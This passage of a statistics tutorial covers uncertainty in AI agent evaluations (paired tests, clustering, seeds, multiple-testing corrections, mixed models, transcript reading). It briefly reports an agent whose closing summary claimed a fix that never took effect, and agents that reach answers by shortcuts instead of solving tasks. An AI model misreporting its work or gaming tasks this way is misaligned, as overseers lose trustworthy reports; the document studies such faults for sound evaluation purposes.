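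If the five rounds are copies, averaging them gives the same 1s, −1s and 0s as a single round. The standard error stays at 3.1 points and the interval at −0.1 to 12.1, so the copies don't make the interval too narrow, even if the team hasn't noticed them. If the rounds are separate runs, averaging cancels part of the run-to-run noise. The variance formula used to size the experiment then gives a variance per task of 0.052, down from 0.196, and a standard error of 1.6 points. The same gain of 6 points would have an interval from 2.8 to 9.2.

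Over all five rounds, model A gained 4.0 points, not 6, so the correct interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2. The tool very probably helps on tasks of this kind (p is about 0.01), but the team required the lower end of the interval to exceed 3 points, and it is only 0.8. If the claim covers only these 200 tasks, the standard error is 1.34 and the interval runs from 1.4 to 6.6, which doesn't meet the requirement either.

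How much pooling understates the standard error depends on the data. With five separate runs per task, pooling would give model A's gain a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.6. The difference is fairly small because most of the variance in this comparison is independent run-to-run noise. With 20 runs per task, the pooled standard error would be too small by more than a third. Averaging each task's runs takes only one extra line of code, so it makes sense to do it in every case.

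Another shortcut, counting a task as solved if most of its five runs succeed and then using McNemar's test, throws away information. For example, a task that goes from one success in five to two still counts as unsolved in both arms. Kübler and colleagues measured a similar loss on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, using a partial-credit score. One compressed model scored 1.0 point lower than the original. The difference had p = 0.001 with the full scores and p = 0.047 after rounding every score to pass or fail.

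### Tasks from the same repository

Averaging accounts for repeated runs of one task, but results for tasks from the same repository can also be correlated. Suppose the 200 tasks come from ten repositories with 20 tasks each, and the memory tool is especially useful in one large, badly documented repository. Tasks from that repository will then tend to show gains together.

A *clustered standard error* allows for this. In Miller's version for paired comparisons, the team takes each task's difference minus the average gain, adds these deviations within each repository, squares the ten totals, and adds the squares:

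SE = (1/*N*) √( Σ (total deviation in a repository)² )

If the deviations within a repository are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they mostly have the same sign, their totals are large, and squaring those totals makes the standard error larger.

If the 18 tasks on which the tool helps are spread randomly across the repositories, the clustered standard error is about 1.6 points, as before. If all 18 belong to one repository, it is about 4 points, as large as the gain. The team would then have good evidence that the tool helps in that repository, but almost none about its effect in a repository outside the ten tested.

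Ordinary clustering is usually milder. For groups of equal size *k*, the variance grows by the *design effect*

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ for 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories, and found a median of 0.034. That sounds negligible, but with 20 tasks per repository it multiplies the variance by 1.65. If the same share applied to the memory tool's gains, model A's interval would widen from 0.8–7.2 to −0.1–8.1, and the gain would no longer differ significantly from zero.

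The similarity within a repository may well be smaller for paired differences. When Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the median fell to 0.012. Much of the similarity is therefore shared difficulty, and pairing removes difficulty that the arms share. The team should still compute the clustered version, because pairing doesn't remove differences in how much the tool helps.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups, because a sample from one or two groups contains almost no information about how groups differ. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and checked how often a 95% interval contained the submission's score on the full benchmark. The intervals came from resampling whole repositories, which serves the same purpose as a clustered standard error. They contained the full score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with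 one. With one repository, the interval that ignored clustering contained it 83% of the time.

Estimating ρ from ten other submissions and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect did bring the success rate to 94 or 95%. A team with no earlier results can restrict its claim to the repositories it tested.

The groups should be based on whatever would change in a new benchmark. On MATH-500, Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty level, and the design effect predicted the extra spread quite well when each sample took all its problems from a few groups. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels, the extra spread disappeared. A new coding benchmark would probably use different repositories, so the team in the constructed example should cluster by repository. It doesn't need to cluster by difficulty if the new benchmark would have the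 same proportion of easy and hard tasks.

### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The team draws 200 tasks from its 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten runs of each task it draws, computes the gain, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gains form the interval. Both arms must use the same draw to preserve the pairing. If tasks from the same repository are related, the team draws whole repositories instead of tasks.

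For an average gain, the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer as the formula, so Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. It is useful for measures without a simple formula, such as the price per solved task.

A *two-level bootstrap* resamples tasks, then resamples five runs per arm within each sampled task. This counts the run-to-run noise twice, because the task averages already contain it. For model A, it would give a standard error of about 2.0 points instead of 1.6. Resampling whole tasks is enough for a claim about tasks of this kind.

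If the claim covers only these 200 tasks, the team can use the second level alone, keeping every task and resampling only the runs. With five runs per task, this gives 1.2 points, which is slightly too low because the variance within a sample of five is, on average, only 4/5 of the true variance. Multiplying by √(5/4) corrects it to 1.34 points.

### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test extends McNemar's idea to averages. If the memory tool has no effect on a task, the labels "baseline" and "treatment" are arbitrary there, and swapping them only changes the sign of the difference. The procedure is:

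1. Compute the average difference for each of the 200 tasks, and the overall gain.
2. Toss a coin for each task and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin comes up heads.
3. Compute the overall gain again, and repeat from step 2 until there are, say, 9,999 simulated gains.
4. Count the simulated gains at least as far from zero as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000.

The result is the p-value. Adding 1 includes the real data among the possible arrangements and prevents a p-value of exactly zero. With one pass-or-fail run per task, the procedure gives almost the same answer as McNemar's exact test. The procedure needs no normal approximation, but it assumes that tasks are independent. If they aren't, the team should flip the signs of all the task differences in a repository together. Ten repositories allow 1,024 arrangements, so the smallest two-sided p-value is about 0.002.

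Kübler and colleagues used this test on gpt-oss-20b, which they ran 24 times on every question of two small benchmarks. Cutting the model's maximum context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered its accuracy by 7.0 points, with p = 0.00001, the smallest value their 100,000 flips could produce. When they reran the model unchanged, its accuracy was 0.5 points higher than in the first run, and the one-sided test for a drop in accuracy gave p = 0.76.

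### Small benchmarks

The intervals above use the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume that an average over many tasks follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this assumption fails too often on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The failure is most visible when an agent solves every task. With 20 of 20 solved, the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail. With 19 of 20 solved, the interval extends to 105%.

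Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The ordinary bootstrap did no better, since resampling 20 successes out of 20 can only produce successes. When questions came in groups, clustered intervals also contained the true rate too rarely on small benchmarks.

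For a single success rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 20 successes in 20 tasks, both give a lower limit of about 84%, which is more sensible than 100%.

Whether 92.5% coverage is a serious shortfall depends on the score. By the binomial formula, a normal interval from 100 questions contains the true rate about 94% of the time when that rate is 50%, but only 88% of the time when it is 95%. Miller's formulas are fine for model A, which solves about half of 200 tasks, but they would be a poor choice for a strong agent that fails three of 50 tasks.

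The number of discordant pairs is a better guide than the number of tasks to how much evidence a paired comparison provides. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks once per arm, and the memory tool wins four discordant pairs and loses none. The paired formula gives a gain of 20 points with an interval from 2.5 to 37.5, which excludes zero. However, the exact p-value is 0.125, because four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a program for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and an approximation otherwise.

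For the memory tool and similar comparisons, these methods fit the following cases:

| Data | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail run per task | McNemar's exact test, plus the paired standard error for the size of the gain |
| Several runs per task, at least a few hundred tasks | Averages within tasks and their paired standard error |
| Several runs per task or partial credit, few tasks | Averages within tasks and the sign-flip test |
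| Tasks from many repositories | Clustered standard error, or a bootstrap of whole repositories |
| Tasks from very few repositories | Interval widened with ρ from earlier results, or a claim about those repositories only |
| A measure without a simple formula | Bootstrap of whole tasks |
| One arm's success rate on a small benchmark | Wilson or Bayesian interval |

### Crashes, timeouts and missing runs

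All these methods assume that every run has a score. Some runs crash or go missing, and the first thing to check is whether this happens equally often in both arms. Suppose that, after the permitted repeat, 30 of model A's 1,000 treatment runs and 10 of its 1,000 baseline runs still have no score. Among the scored runs, the treatment arm solves 524 of 970 and the baseline 495 of 990, so the success rates are still 54.0% and 50.0%.

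The team should average the crash rates within tasks before testing whether the tool causes crashes, because the 30 missing runs might come from six tasks that crash every time. McNemar's test on the 30–10 split gives p = 0.002 if no pair lost both runs, but it repeats the pooling error and so may overstate the evidence.

The rule for scoring these runs can change the conclusion. The team's plan excludes pairs that fail twice for a reason outside the agent, which leaves the gain near 4.0 points. Counting every missing run as unsolved would give 52.4% and 49.5%, a gain of 2.9 points. That rule is right if the memory tool caused the crashes. The team has to use the logs to decide which rule applies to each failure, ideally without looking at which arm it came from. Abbas and colleagues likewise ask contributors to read the logs when an agent fails every sample, to rule out an obvious, fixable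 fault.

The team should also work out how much the missing runs could matter at most. In the worst case for the tool, all 30 missing treatment runs would have failed and all 10 missing baseline runs would have succeeded:

| Assumption about the missing runs | Treatment | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the tool | 52.4% | 50.5% | 1.9 points |
| All unsolved | 52.4% | 49.5% | 2.9 points |
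| Same success rate as the other runs | 54.0% | 50.0% | 4.0 points |
| Best case for the tool | 55.4% | 49.5% | 5.9 points |

The range from worst to best is 4 points wide, the sum of the missing shares in the two arms (3% and 1%). Extra rounds won't narrow it if runs keep going missing at the same rate. Sampling noise adds further uncertainty. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the interval in the worst case would run from −1.3 to 5.1. The worst case is very pessimistic, but a conclusion that holds even there doesn't depend on how the missing runs would have turned out.

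Missing runs are seldom random. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked 11 models to list the structural parts of 19 prompts, three times each, and compared the lists from repeated runs. Of the 627 planned outputs, 70 were lost. Sarkar warns that these losses were not random, because a model that fails on a prompt is more likely to fail on it again. Consistent with this, four of the 209 combinations of model and prompt lost all three runs, while random losses at the same rate would produce only 0.3 such combinations on average. The results therefore overrepresent models and prompts with fewer failures.

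The distortion can be large. In an earlier part of the same study, two versions of the MiniMax model had average agreement scores of 0.96 and 0.70, but one average came from three prompts and the other from six. On the two prompts that both versions completed, both scored 1.00. The constructed team avoids this error by comparing the arms only on tasks where both have scores, so the claim covers only those tasks.

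A timeout in the test software can also look like a failure of the model. Sarkar first concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, then noticed that the client program timed out after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure. In a later test of 11 current models, one needed 77.7 seconds to return a valid answer. Sarkar withdrew the conclusion, although the original cause remains uncertain because the provider has since retired the DeepSeek model. In the memory-tool comparison, a hidden timeout would probably remove the long treatment runs in which the agent used its notes most.

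Repeated runs create the opposite problem, because some pairs then have two sets of results. Sarkar measured some prompts in more than one campaign and compared two reasonable rules for choosing between the results, preferring either the campaign with the larger time budget or the earliest one. The choice changed the figures for four of eight models, and the share of cases with perfect agreement was 27.6% under one rule and 20.5% under the other. The constructed team should therefore state in its retry rule which result counts. If the team reruns a failed pair, both new scores replace the old ones, even if one of the original runs had finished and solved its task.

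## Combining results over seeds and models

The team ran models B and C on the same 200 tasks as model A. In round 3, A scored 6 points higher with the memory tool, B scored 5 points higher and C scored 1 point lower, an average gain of 3.3 points. Counting every task on every model as a separate observation would give 600 observations for that round. Whether that count is right depends on what the runs share and on what the team wants to claim.

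### Runs that share a task or a seed

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, a study of attacks on tool-using agents, warns against running four models on three tasks and reporting twelve observations. The four runs of a task share its structure and difficulty, so their results tend to be similar, and a bootstrap that resamples the twelve runs will make the overall result look too certain. Ecologists call this mistake *pseudo-replication*. If the results for a task have a correlation of 0.7 between models, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, and the twelve runs carry about as much information as four independent ones. Corll recommends resampling whole tasks and stating in the paper that the task is the unit.

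Runs can also share a seed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that answer questions from a store of notes and write their answers back into it. Some of the notes are false at the start, and the outcome is the share of false notes at the end. The seed picks the topic and the false claim, so all models with the same seed face the same topic. In one condition, five models ran with each of nine seeds:

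| Share of variance | After 3 seeds | After 9 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Between seeds | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Between models | 94.4% | 14.2% |
| Remainder | 3.6% | 17.0% |

After three seeds, the choice of model seemed to explain nearly all the variation in results. The seed's share was still 67.6% after 53 seeds, so the nine-seed figure was not due to chance. All five models ended with a mostly false store on four of the nine topics and a mostly true one on the other five. If three of these nine topics are drawn at random, there is a one in six chance that they all come from the same group, which would make the topic appear not to matter.

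The design effect was 3.75, so the 45 runs gave as much information as 12 independent runs. Adding models would hardly have helped, because by the same formula nine seeds with an unlimited number of models are worth 13 independent runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that they should have run more seeds instead of more models. One of their early rankings did not hold up because it used too few seeds. The model that looked cleanest averaged 0.150 on three seeds and 0.729 on seven new ones.

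Ignoring shared seeds distorts the standard error of a paired comparison much less than that of an average over all runs. For the average, it gave a standard error of 0.056 when the correct figure was 0.105. For the difference between two arms that used the same seeds, it gave 0.037 when the correct figure was 0.034. The error is smaller for the difference because the topic's difficulty cancels, but the cancellation isn't always complete. With 44 seeds, the correct standard errors for such differences were 7 to 21% larger than those that ignored the shared seeds.

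### What a few seeds can establish

When the seed is the unit of replication, each seed supplies one number, the difference between the arms. The sign-flip test then reverses the signs of these numbers instead of the signs of the task differences. With *n* seeds there are 2ⁿ sign patterns. Even if every seed favours the treatment, the observed pattern and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/2ⁿ:

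| Paired seeds | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |

Six seeds are therefore the minimum for significance at the 5% level, however large the effect. A t-test can give a lower p-value with three seeds, but only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed, and three differences are too few to confirm that. *Identical Runs, Different Results* mentions that the guidance for MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, is to use at least three seeds.

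The p-value for model A depends heavily on the choice of unit. Its gains in the five rounds were 5, 0, 6, 0 and 9 points, and a sign-flip test on these numbers gives p = 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for the analysis by task. The analysis by task is right if the runs within a round share only their label, as they do when every run samples its tokens independently. If each round used its own fault schedule or a newly trained model, the round would be the unit, and five rounds would be too few.

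Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used eight paired seeds to compare a new training method with several existing ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search for evidence. The methods in each pair share a seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of the training data. An answer counts only if it is correct and cites the complete supporting evidence. The new method beat two alternatives on two sets of questions by 3.9 to 5.8 points, leading on all eight seeds in each of the four comparisons. All four comparisons therefore have the same p-value, 0.0078, although the gains differ in size.

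These were four of six planned tests, and a correction for six tests (explained below) raises 0.0078 to 0.047. With seven seeds it would have been 0.094, so eight seeds was the minimum that allowed any of the comparisons to pass. The other two tests measured the effect of a single training update. The gains were 0.12 and 0.36 points, neither significant, and the intervals exclude gains above 0.8 points. To compute their intervals, Meng and colleagues resampled the seeds and the groups of questions that share source documents, keeping both methods of a pair together. The result applies only to retraining this base model, since they trained no other.

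Eight seeds are enough to detect a large effect but may miss a small one. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents with and without a recurrent memory to find an object in a grid world. He used 30 paired seeds and replayed each trained agent three times on 64 test maps. From the spread between seeds, he calculated that detecting a 20-point gap takes 3 seeds, a 10-point gap 11, and a 5-point gap 43. The figure of 3 seeds is too low because it assumes that the spread is known. His figures imply a standard deviation of about 11.7 points per seed, so a 20-point gap over three seeds would typically be 3.0 standard errors, but a t-test with three seeds requires 4.3.

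Replaying each agent three times instead of once would reduce the number of seeds needed only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation is between trained agents. Replaying helps much more with another common measure, whether an agent has "acquired" the task according to its learning curve. On this measure, replaying the same agents changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with a recurrent memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquire the task would take 93 seeds with one evaluation per agent and 46 with three.

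Adding seeds or replays is an inefficient way to support a claim about new maps. Getting an interval of ±5 points around the gap takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the 64 test maps, and 178 if it covers maps in general. Reveron-Fonseca instead recommends adding maps, which serve as the tasks here.

### Three models, or models in general

An average over models A, B and C can support a claim about those three models or about language models in general. Statisticians call the model a *fixed effect* in the first case and a *random effect* in the second.

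For the three models alone, the team can bootstrap whole tasks as before, keeping all three models' runs on each task it draws and averaging the three gains. The models must share the same drawn tasks because the tool may help on the same tasks whichever model uses it, in which case an unrepresentative set of tasks would shift all three gains in the same direction. Suppose models B and C are as noisy as A, and the tool's effects on a task have a correlation of 0.5 between models. With five rounds, the joint bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.1 points, while drawing tasks separately for each model would give 0.9.

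An estimate of the average gain for models in general has a sample size of three, because there is one gain per model. The gains of 6, 5 and −1 points have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so their mean has a standard error of 3.8/√3 = 2.2 points. With three values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 rather than 1.96, so the interval is 3.3 ± 9.4 points.

| | A | B | C | Mean | Interval for these three models | Interval for models in general |
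|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 3.3 | −0.4 to 7.0 | −6.1 to 12.7 |
| All five rounds | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.0 to 5.2 | −2.6 to 8.8 |

With all five rounds, the team can claim that the tool raises the average success rate of these three models on tasks of this kind, but not that it helps language models in general, because an average loss of 2.6 points is still compatible with the data. More rounds with the same models wouldn't show how a fourth model would respond. The interval in the last column is for other models on the same 200 tasks, and allowing for new tasks as well would make it slightly wider.

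If more models showed the same average and spread as these three, five models would be enough to exclude zero. A team that wanted 80% power would plan for about seven. But the spread is estimated from only three gains, and the true standard deviation between models could be anywhere from 1.2 to 14 points, so seven is only a first guess.

A more basic objection is that nobody draws models at random. A team uses the models it can afford and has access to, and these are often related. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models, of which three are versions of Mistral-7B and two are versions of Yi-6B. If related models respond alike to a change, these six provide little more information than three would. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, and one was a further-trained version of another.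 Readers may also care about next year's models, which nobody can sample today.

No formula removes this objection. The interval from −2.6 to 8.8 is a useful sign of how little three models can establish, but its 95% confidence level shouldn't be taken literally. The team can improve the comparison by choosing models from different developers, counting closely related models as one, and publishing the gain for each model so that readers can judge which of the three is most like their own.

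### Correcting for several tests

The team's plan calls for a separate comparison on each model, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one "significant" difference in 19% of the simulations. The rate would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but some pairs share a model, so their errors are related.

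The simplest remedy, *Bonferroni's correction*, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection and finds at least as many effects. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value comes out lower than the one before it, it takes the earlier value. The team has four planned tests, one per model and one that asks whether the gain is larger on tasks that need changes in several files. Suppose the last of these gives p = 0.04:

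| Test | p | Multiplier | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.003 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Model A | 0.013 | 3 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Several files against one | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Model C | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |

Without a correction, three of the four results are significant. Holm's method keeps two and Bonferroni's keeps one.

The same procedure applies to Bin and colleagues' comparisons of terminal agents in the previous section. Three scaffolds on two models make six agents and 15 possible pairs. After a correction for 15 tests, the result with p = 0.0001 remains significant by a wide margin, but the one with p = 0.050 is not significant.

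Whether a correction is necessary depends on the decision. If the team will ship the tool when at least one model benefits, it has three chances to be wrong and should correct for them. If it will ship only when all three models show a significant gain, it needs no correction, because a single false positive can't trigger the decision. (In the example the team would not ship under its own rule anyway, since no model's interval lies above 3 points.)

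### "It works on A but not on C"

After Holm's correction, the tool's effect is significant on model A (p = 0.039) but not on model C (p = 0.76). Neither test compares the two models, so a claim that the tool works on A but not on C needs a test of the difference between their gains. The gains are 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.1 under the assumptions above. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 7.6 points (p = 0.10), so the tool may help both models equally. Even a gain of 3.1 points on model C, only 0.9 points below the gain on A, would have missed significance (p = 0.055 before any correction).

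An effect that depends on the model is called an *interaction*. The test for it is a difference of differences, the gain on one model minus the gain on the other. This difference combines the noise of four averages, while a single gain combines the noise of two. If the four averages are equally noisy and independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single gain. Detecting an interaction as large as the gain then takes twice as many runs per arm and model as detecting the gain, and detecting an interaction half as large takes eight times as many.

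*Identical Runs, Different Results* had enough runs to look for interactions. In each run, a coding agent tried to improve a program that predicts late flights. The score is the chance that the resulting predictor ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. Three scaffolds, pi, Hermes and OpenCode, each ran 52 times with the model GLM-5.3 Flash and 52 times with the larger GLM-5.3. Leaving out the runs that broke the task's rules or produced programs that couldn't be scored, the averages were:

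| Scaffold | GLM-5.3 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7513 | 0.0152 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7446 | 0.0067 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7455 | 0.0055 |

All three scaffolds gained from the larger model, but pi gained the most. Its gain exceeded OpenCode's by 0.0097 (standard error 0.0029) and Hermes's by 0.0085 (standard error 0.0032). After Holm's correction for the three pairs of scaffolds, the p-values for these differences of differences were 0.003 and 0.015. Testing each gain separately for significance would not have revealed the differences between gains. Pi also moved from last place on the smaller model to first on the larger one.

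The paper presents this result as exploratory because the pattern emerged only after the runs were complete. A switch from GLM-5.3 Flash to a DeepSeek model also favoured pi, but this is not an independent replication because both comparisons use the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs. If pi was unlucky in those runs, its measured gain is too large in both comparisons. When the finished programs predicted flights from a later year, pi still gained the most, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from noise. All the runs used the same task, so the 52 repetitions can't show whether the interaction occurs on other tasks.

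### Mixed models

Separate tests for each pair of models soon become unwieldy, particularly when some runs are missing. A *mixed model* (a statistical model, not a language model) describes all the scores with one equation. Mandujano Reyes uses this one for questions that belong to different subjects:

score = μ + αₘ + *u*ₛ + δᵢ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, and αₘ is language model *m*'s difference from it. *u*ₛ is the easiness of subject *s*, δᵢ is the easiness of question *i* compared with the rest of its subject, and ε is the remainder. The αₘ are fixed effects, so each language model gets its own estimate, and the results apply only to those models. Subjects and questions are random effects, so they are treated as draws from a larger population, and the fit gives an estimate of how much they vary.

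He applied this to six small models, using one recorded answer per model to each of 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8 to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly in ordinary paired tests and 3 after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. In the mixed model, 2 of those 3 remained significant, and the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. Since two sound methods give different results for that pair, its ranking is best left open.

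His first attempt left out the question term δᵢ and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Including δᵢ, which accounts for the pairing, reduced this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired test. The subject term *u*ₛ alone contributes little to a comparison because every model answers questions from every subject.

For the memory tool, the equation also needs terms for the treatment. One version is

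score = μ + αₘ + δᵢ + (β + *b*ₘ + *v*ᵢ) × *T* + ε,

where *T* is 1 for a run with the tool and 0 for a run without it, and δᵢ is now the easiness of task *i*. The average gain is β, and *b*ₘ and *v*ᵢ are the amounts by which the gain on a particular model or task departs from it. Leaving out *v*ᵢ would understate the standard error in much the same way as pooling the runs. Treating *b*ₘ as a fixed effect answers the question about models A, B and C, and treating it as a random effect answers the one about models in general.

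The second choice is risky with only three models. Part of the spread in the gains of 4.0, 4.8 and 0.5 points is noise, and subtracting it leaves an estimated standard deviation of 1.7 points between models. Even if 1.7 were the true value, in about one in three such experiments noise would make the three gains so similar that the estimate would be zero. The program would then report an interval that does not account for differences between models. Mandujano Reyes had this problem in a simulation where he had built in variation between groups of questions. His program estimated that the groups did not vary, and it gave no warning.

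### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* can use the same equation, but starts from a *prior*, an explicit assumption about how much the gains are likely to vary between models, and updates it with the data. It also pulls each model's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the data are noisy. With the estimate of 1.7 points, the gains for models A, B and C would move from 4.0, 4.8 and 0.5 to 3.6, 4.1 and 1.6. This reduces the exaggeration from singling out the best or worst model.

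Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, developed such a method for two classifiers tested on many datasets. They found that analysing all the datasets together gives smaller errors than averaging the results on each one separately. Their method also gives the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent, which a p-value can't provide. The memory-tool team could use the same approach to calculate the probability that the gain exceeds 3 points.

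*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) uses a hierarchical model to separate an agent's ability from the difficulty of each task. The model has an extra parameter for results that vary more between runs than independent coin tosses would. This parameter made the model fit markedly better on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty, which matters most when two agents are close.

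Opinions differ on whether the Bayesian approach should be the default. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the statistics program evalstats, defaults to the conventional approach but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

With only three models, the prior can determine whether the interval for the average gain across models in general excludes zero. If the team knew that the standard deviation of gains between models was 1.7 points, its interval would be 0.5 to 5.7 points, which excludes zero. With no assumption about that standard deviation, the same three gains give an interval of −2.6 to 8.8, which includes zero. A team that reports a Bayesian interval should state its prior and show how the interval changes under a more cautious one.

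## Reading individual runs to check the aggregate result

The calculations for one model and for several models assume that each score is correct. If the memory tool led the agent to copies of the reference solutions, model A's gain would be just as statistically significant, and a mixed-effects model would estimate it just as precisely. Someone on the team has to read transcripts to find out what the scores mean.

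### What a reader can learn

Scores don't show whether the agent used the treatment. In round 3, model A solved 26 tasks only with the memory tool and 14 only without it. If the agent never looked up a note in 10 of the 26 wins, retrieved notes can't explain those 10, although the tool's description in the prompt might have helped. Many of the 26 wins will be luck anyway, since a tool that did nothing would win about as many tasks as the baseline, which won 14. A reader who credits memory for all 26 is therefore probably wrong about some of them.

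A transcript can also make it more or less plausible that the tool caused a win. Suppose the agent looks up a note on which of two settings files takes effect, then edits the right one. That is fairly good evidence, but the agent might have found the file anyway. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that reading logs can locate an agent's failures but can't establish whether the agent would have succeeded without them. Testing that would have required saving the state at each failure and replaying the run with the error corrected, which was beyond their budget. The team in the constructed example could run a similar test on a few wins by deleting the note and resuming the run several times.

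A score can be too high or too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect cases where it was too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because its numerical tolerances were too strict. Kirgis and colleagues estimate that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks lowered the share of tasks solved five times out of five by nearly 50%. That measure is especially fragile because a task is lost if even one of its five runs is wrongly failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts of safety tests and reports refusals and tool faults, which would look like lack of ability in a pass rate.

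An agent's account of its run is weak evidence. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents did office work in web applications, and one task called for a bill dated 20 March. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that its bill was dated 19 March and started to correct it, but never checked whether the correction had worked. Its closing summary gave the date as 20 March, but the database still had the 19th. Checking tool results and final files is therefore more reliable than trusting the agent's summary.

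Finally, the agent may have found the answer instead of solving the task. The team has to define beforehand what makes a success invalid, because readers will otherwise apply different standards. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. Those successes are valid if the claim is about passing hidden tests, but not if it is about writing code that a maintainer would accept.

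### Which runs to read

For round 3, the team could use this plan:

| Pairs | Number | Pairs to read | Pairs that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the treatment succeeds | 26 | All | 1 |
| Only the baseline succeeds | 14 | All | 1 |
| Both succeed | 86 | 30 at random | 2.9 |
| Both fail | 74 | 15 at random | 4.9 |

Reading both runs of each pair means reading 170 transcripts. The team reads the discordant pairs first because the gain depends directly on them. Model A has about 200 discordant pairs over all five rounds, so the team might read a random 60.

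The team adds unusual runs as a separate group. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks whose results vary a lot between attempts, and agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. It also suggests looking at successes with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have taken a shortcut. These runs help the team find faults, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common faults are, because the team chose them for looking odd. If 5 of the 20 shortest successes are invalid, the rate among all successes is probably much lower than 25%.

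As with the tests of the reset, a few clean results can't rule out a serious problem. If 30 randomly chosen runs contain no fault, the fault rate could still be near 10%, or about 100 of model A's 1,000 treatment runs. If all 100 were invalid successes and the baseline had none, they would inflate the gain by 10 points, which is more than the measured gain of 4. It takes about 100 clean runs to lower the highest plausible fault rate to 3%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

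How much the team has to read depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing the purpose first, because it determines how much proof the team needs. A developer who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed incidents. These are easy to verify, so the developer should try to miss as few as possible. A team that wants to correct a score needs to count the faults in each arm, so false alarms matter as much as misses.

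### Hiding the arm from readers

A reader who distrusts the memory tool may look harder for faults in runs that used it. To prevent this, the team gives each transcript a random number and removes the name of the arm and the score. Calls to the memory tool would still reveal the arm, so one group of readers sees copies without those calls and judges whether each success is valid. A second group checks how the agent used the tool and judges any case in which an answer could have reached the agent through its notes. This group can't be blind to the arm because it has to see the calls.

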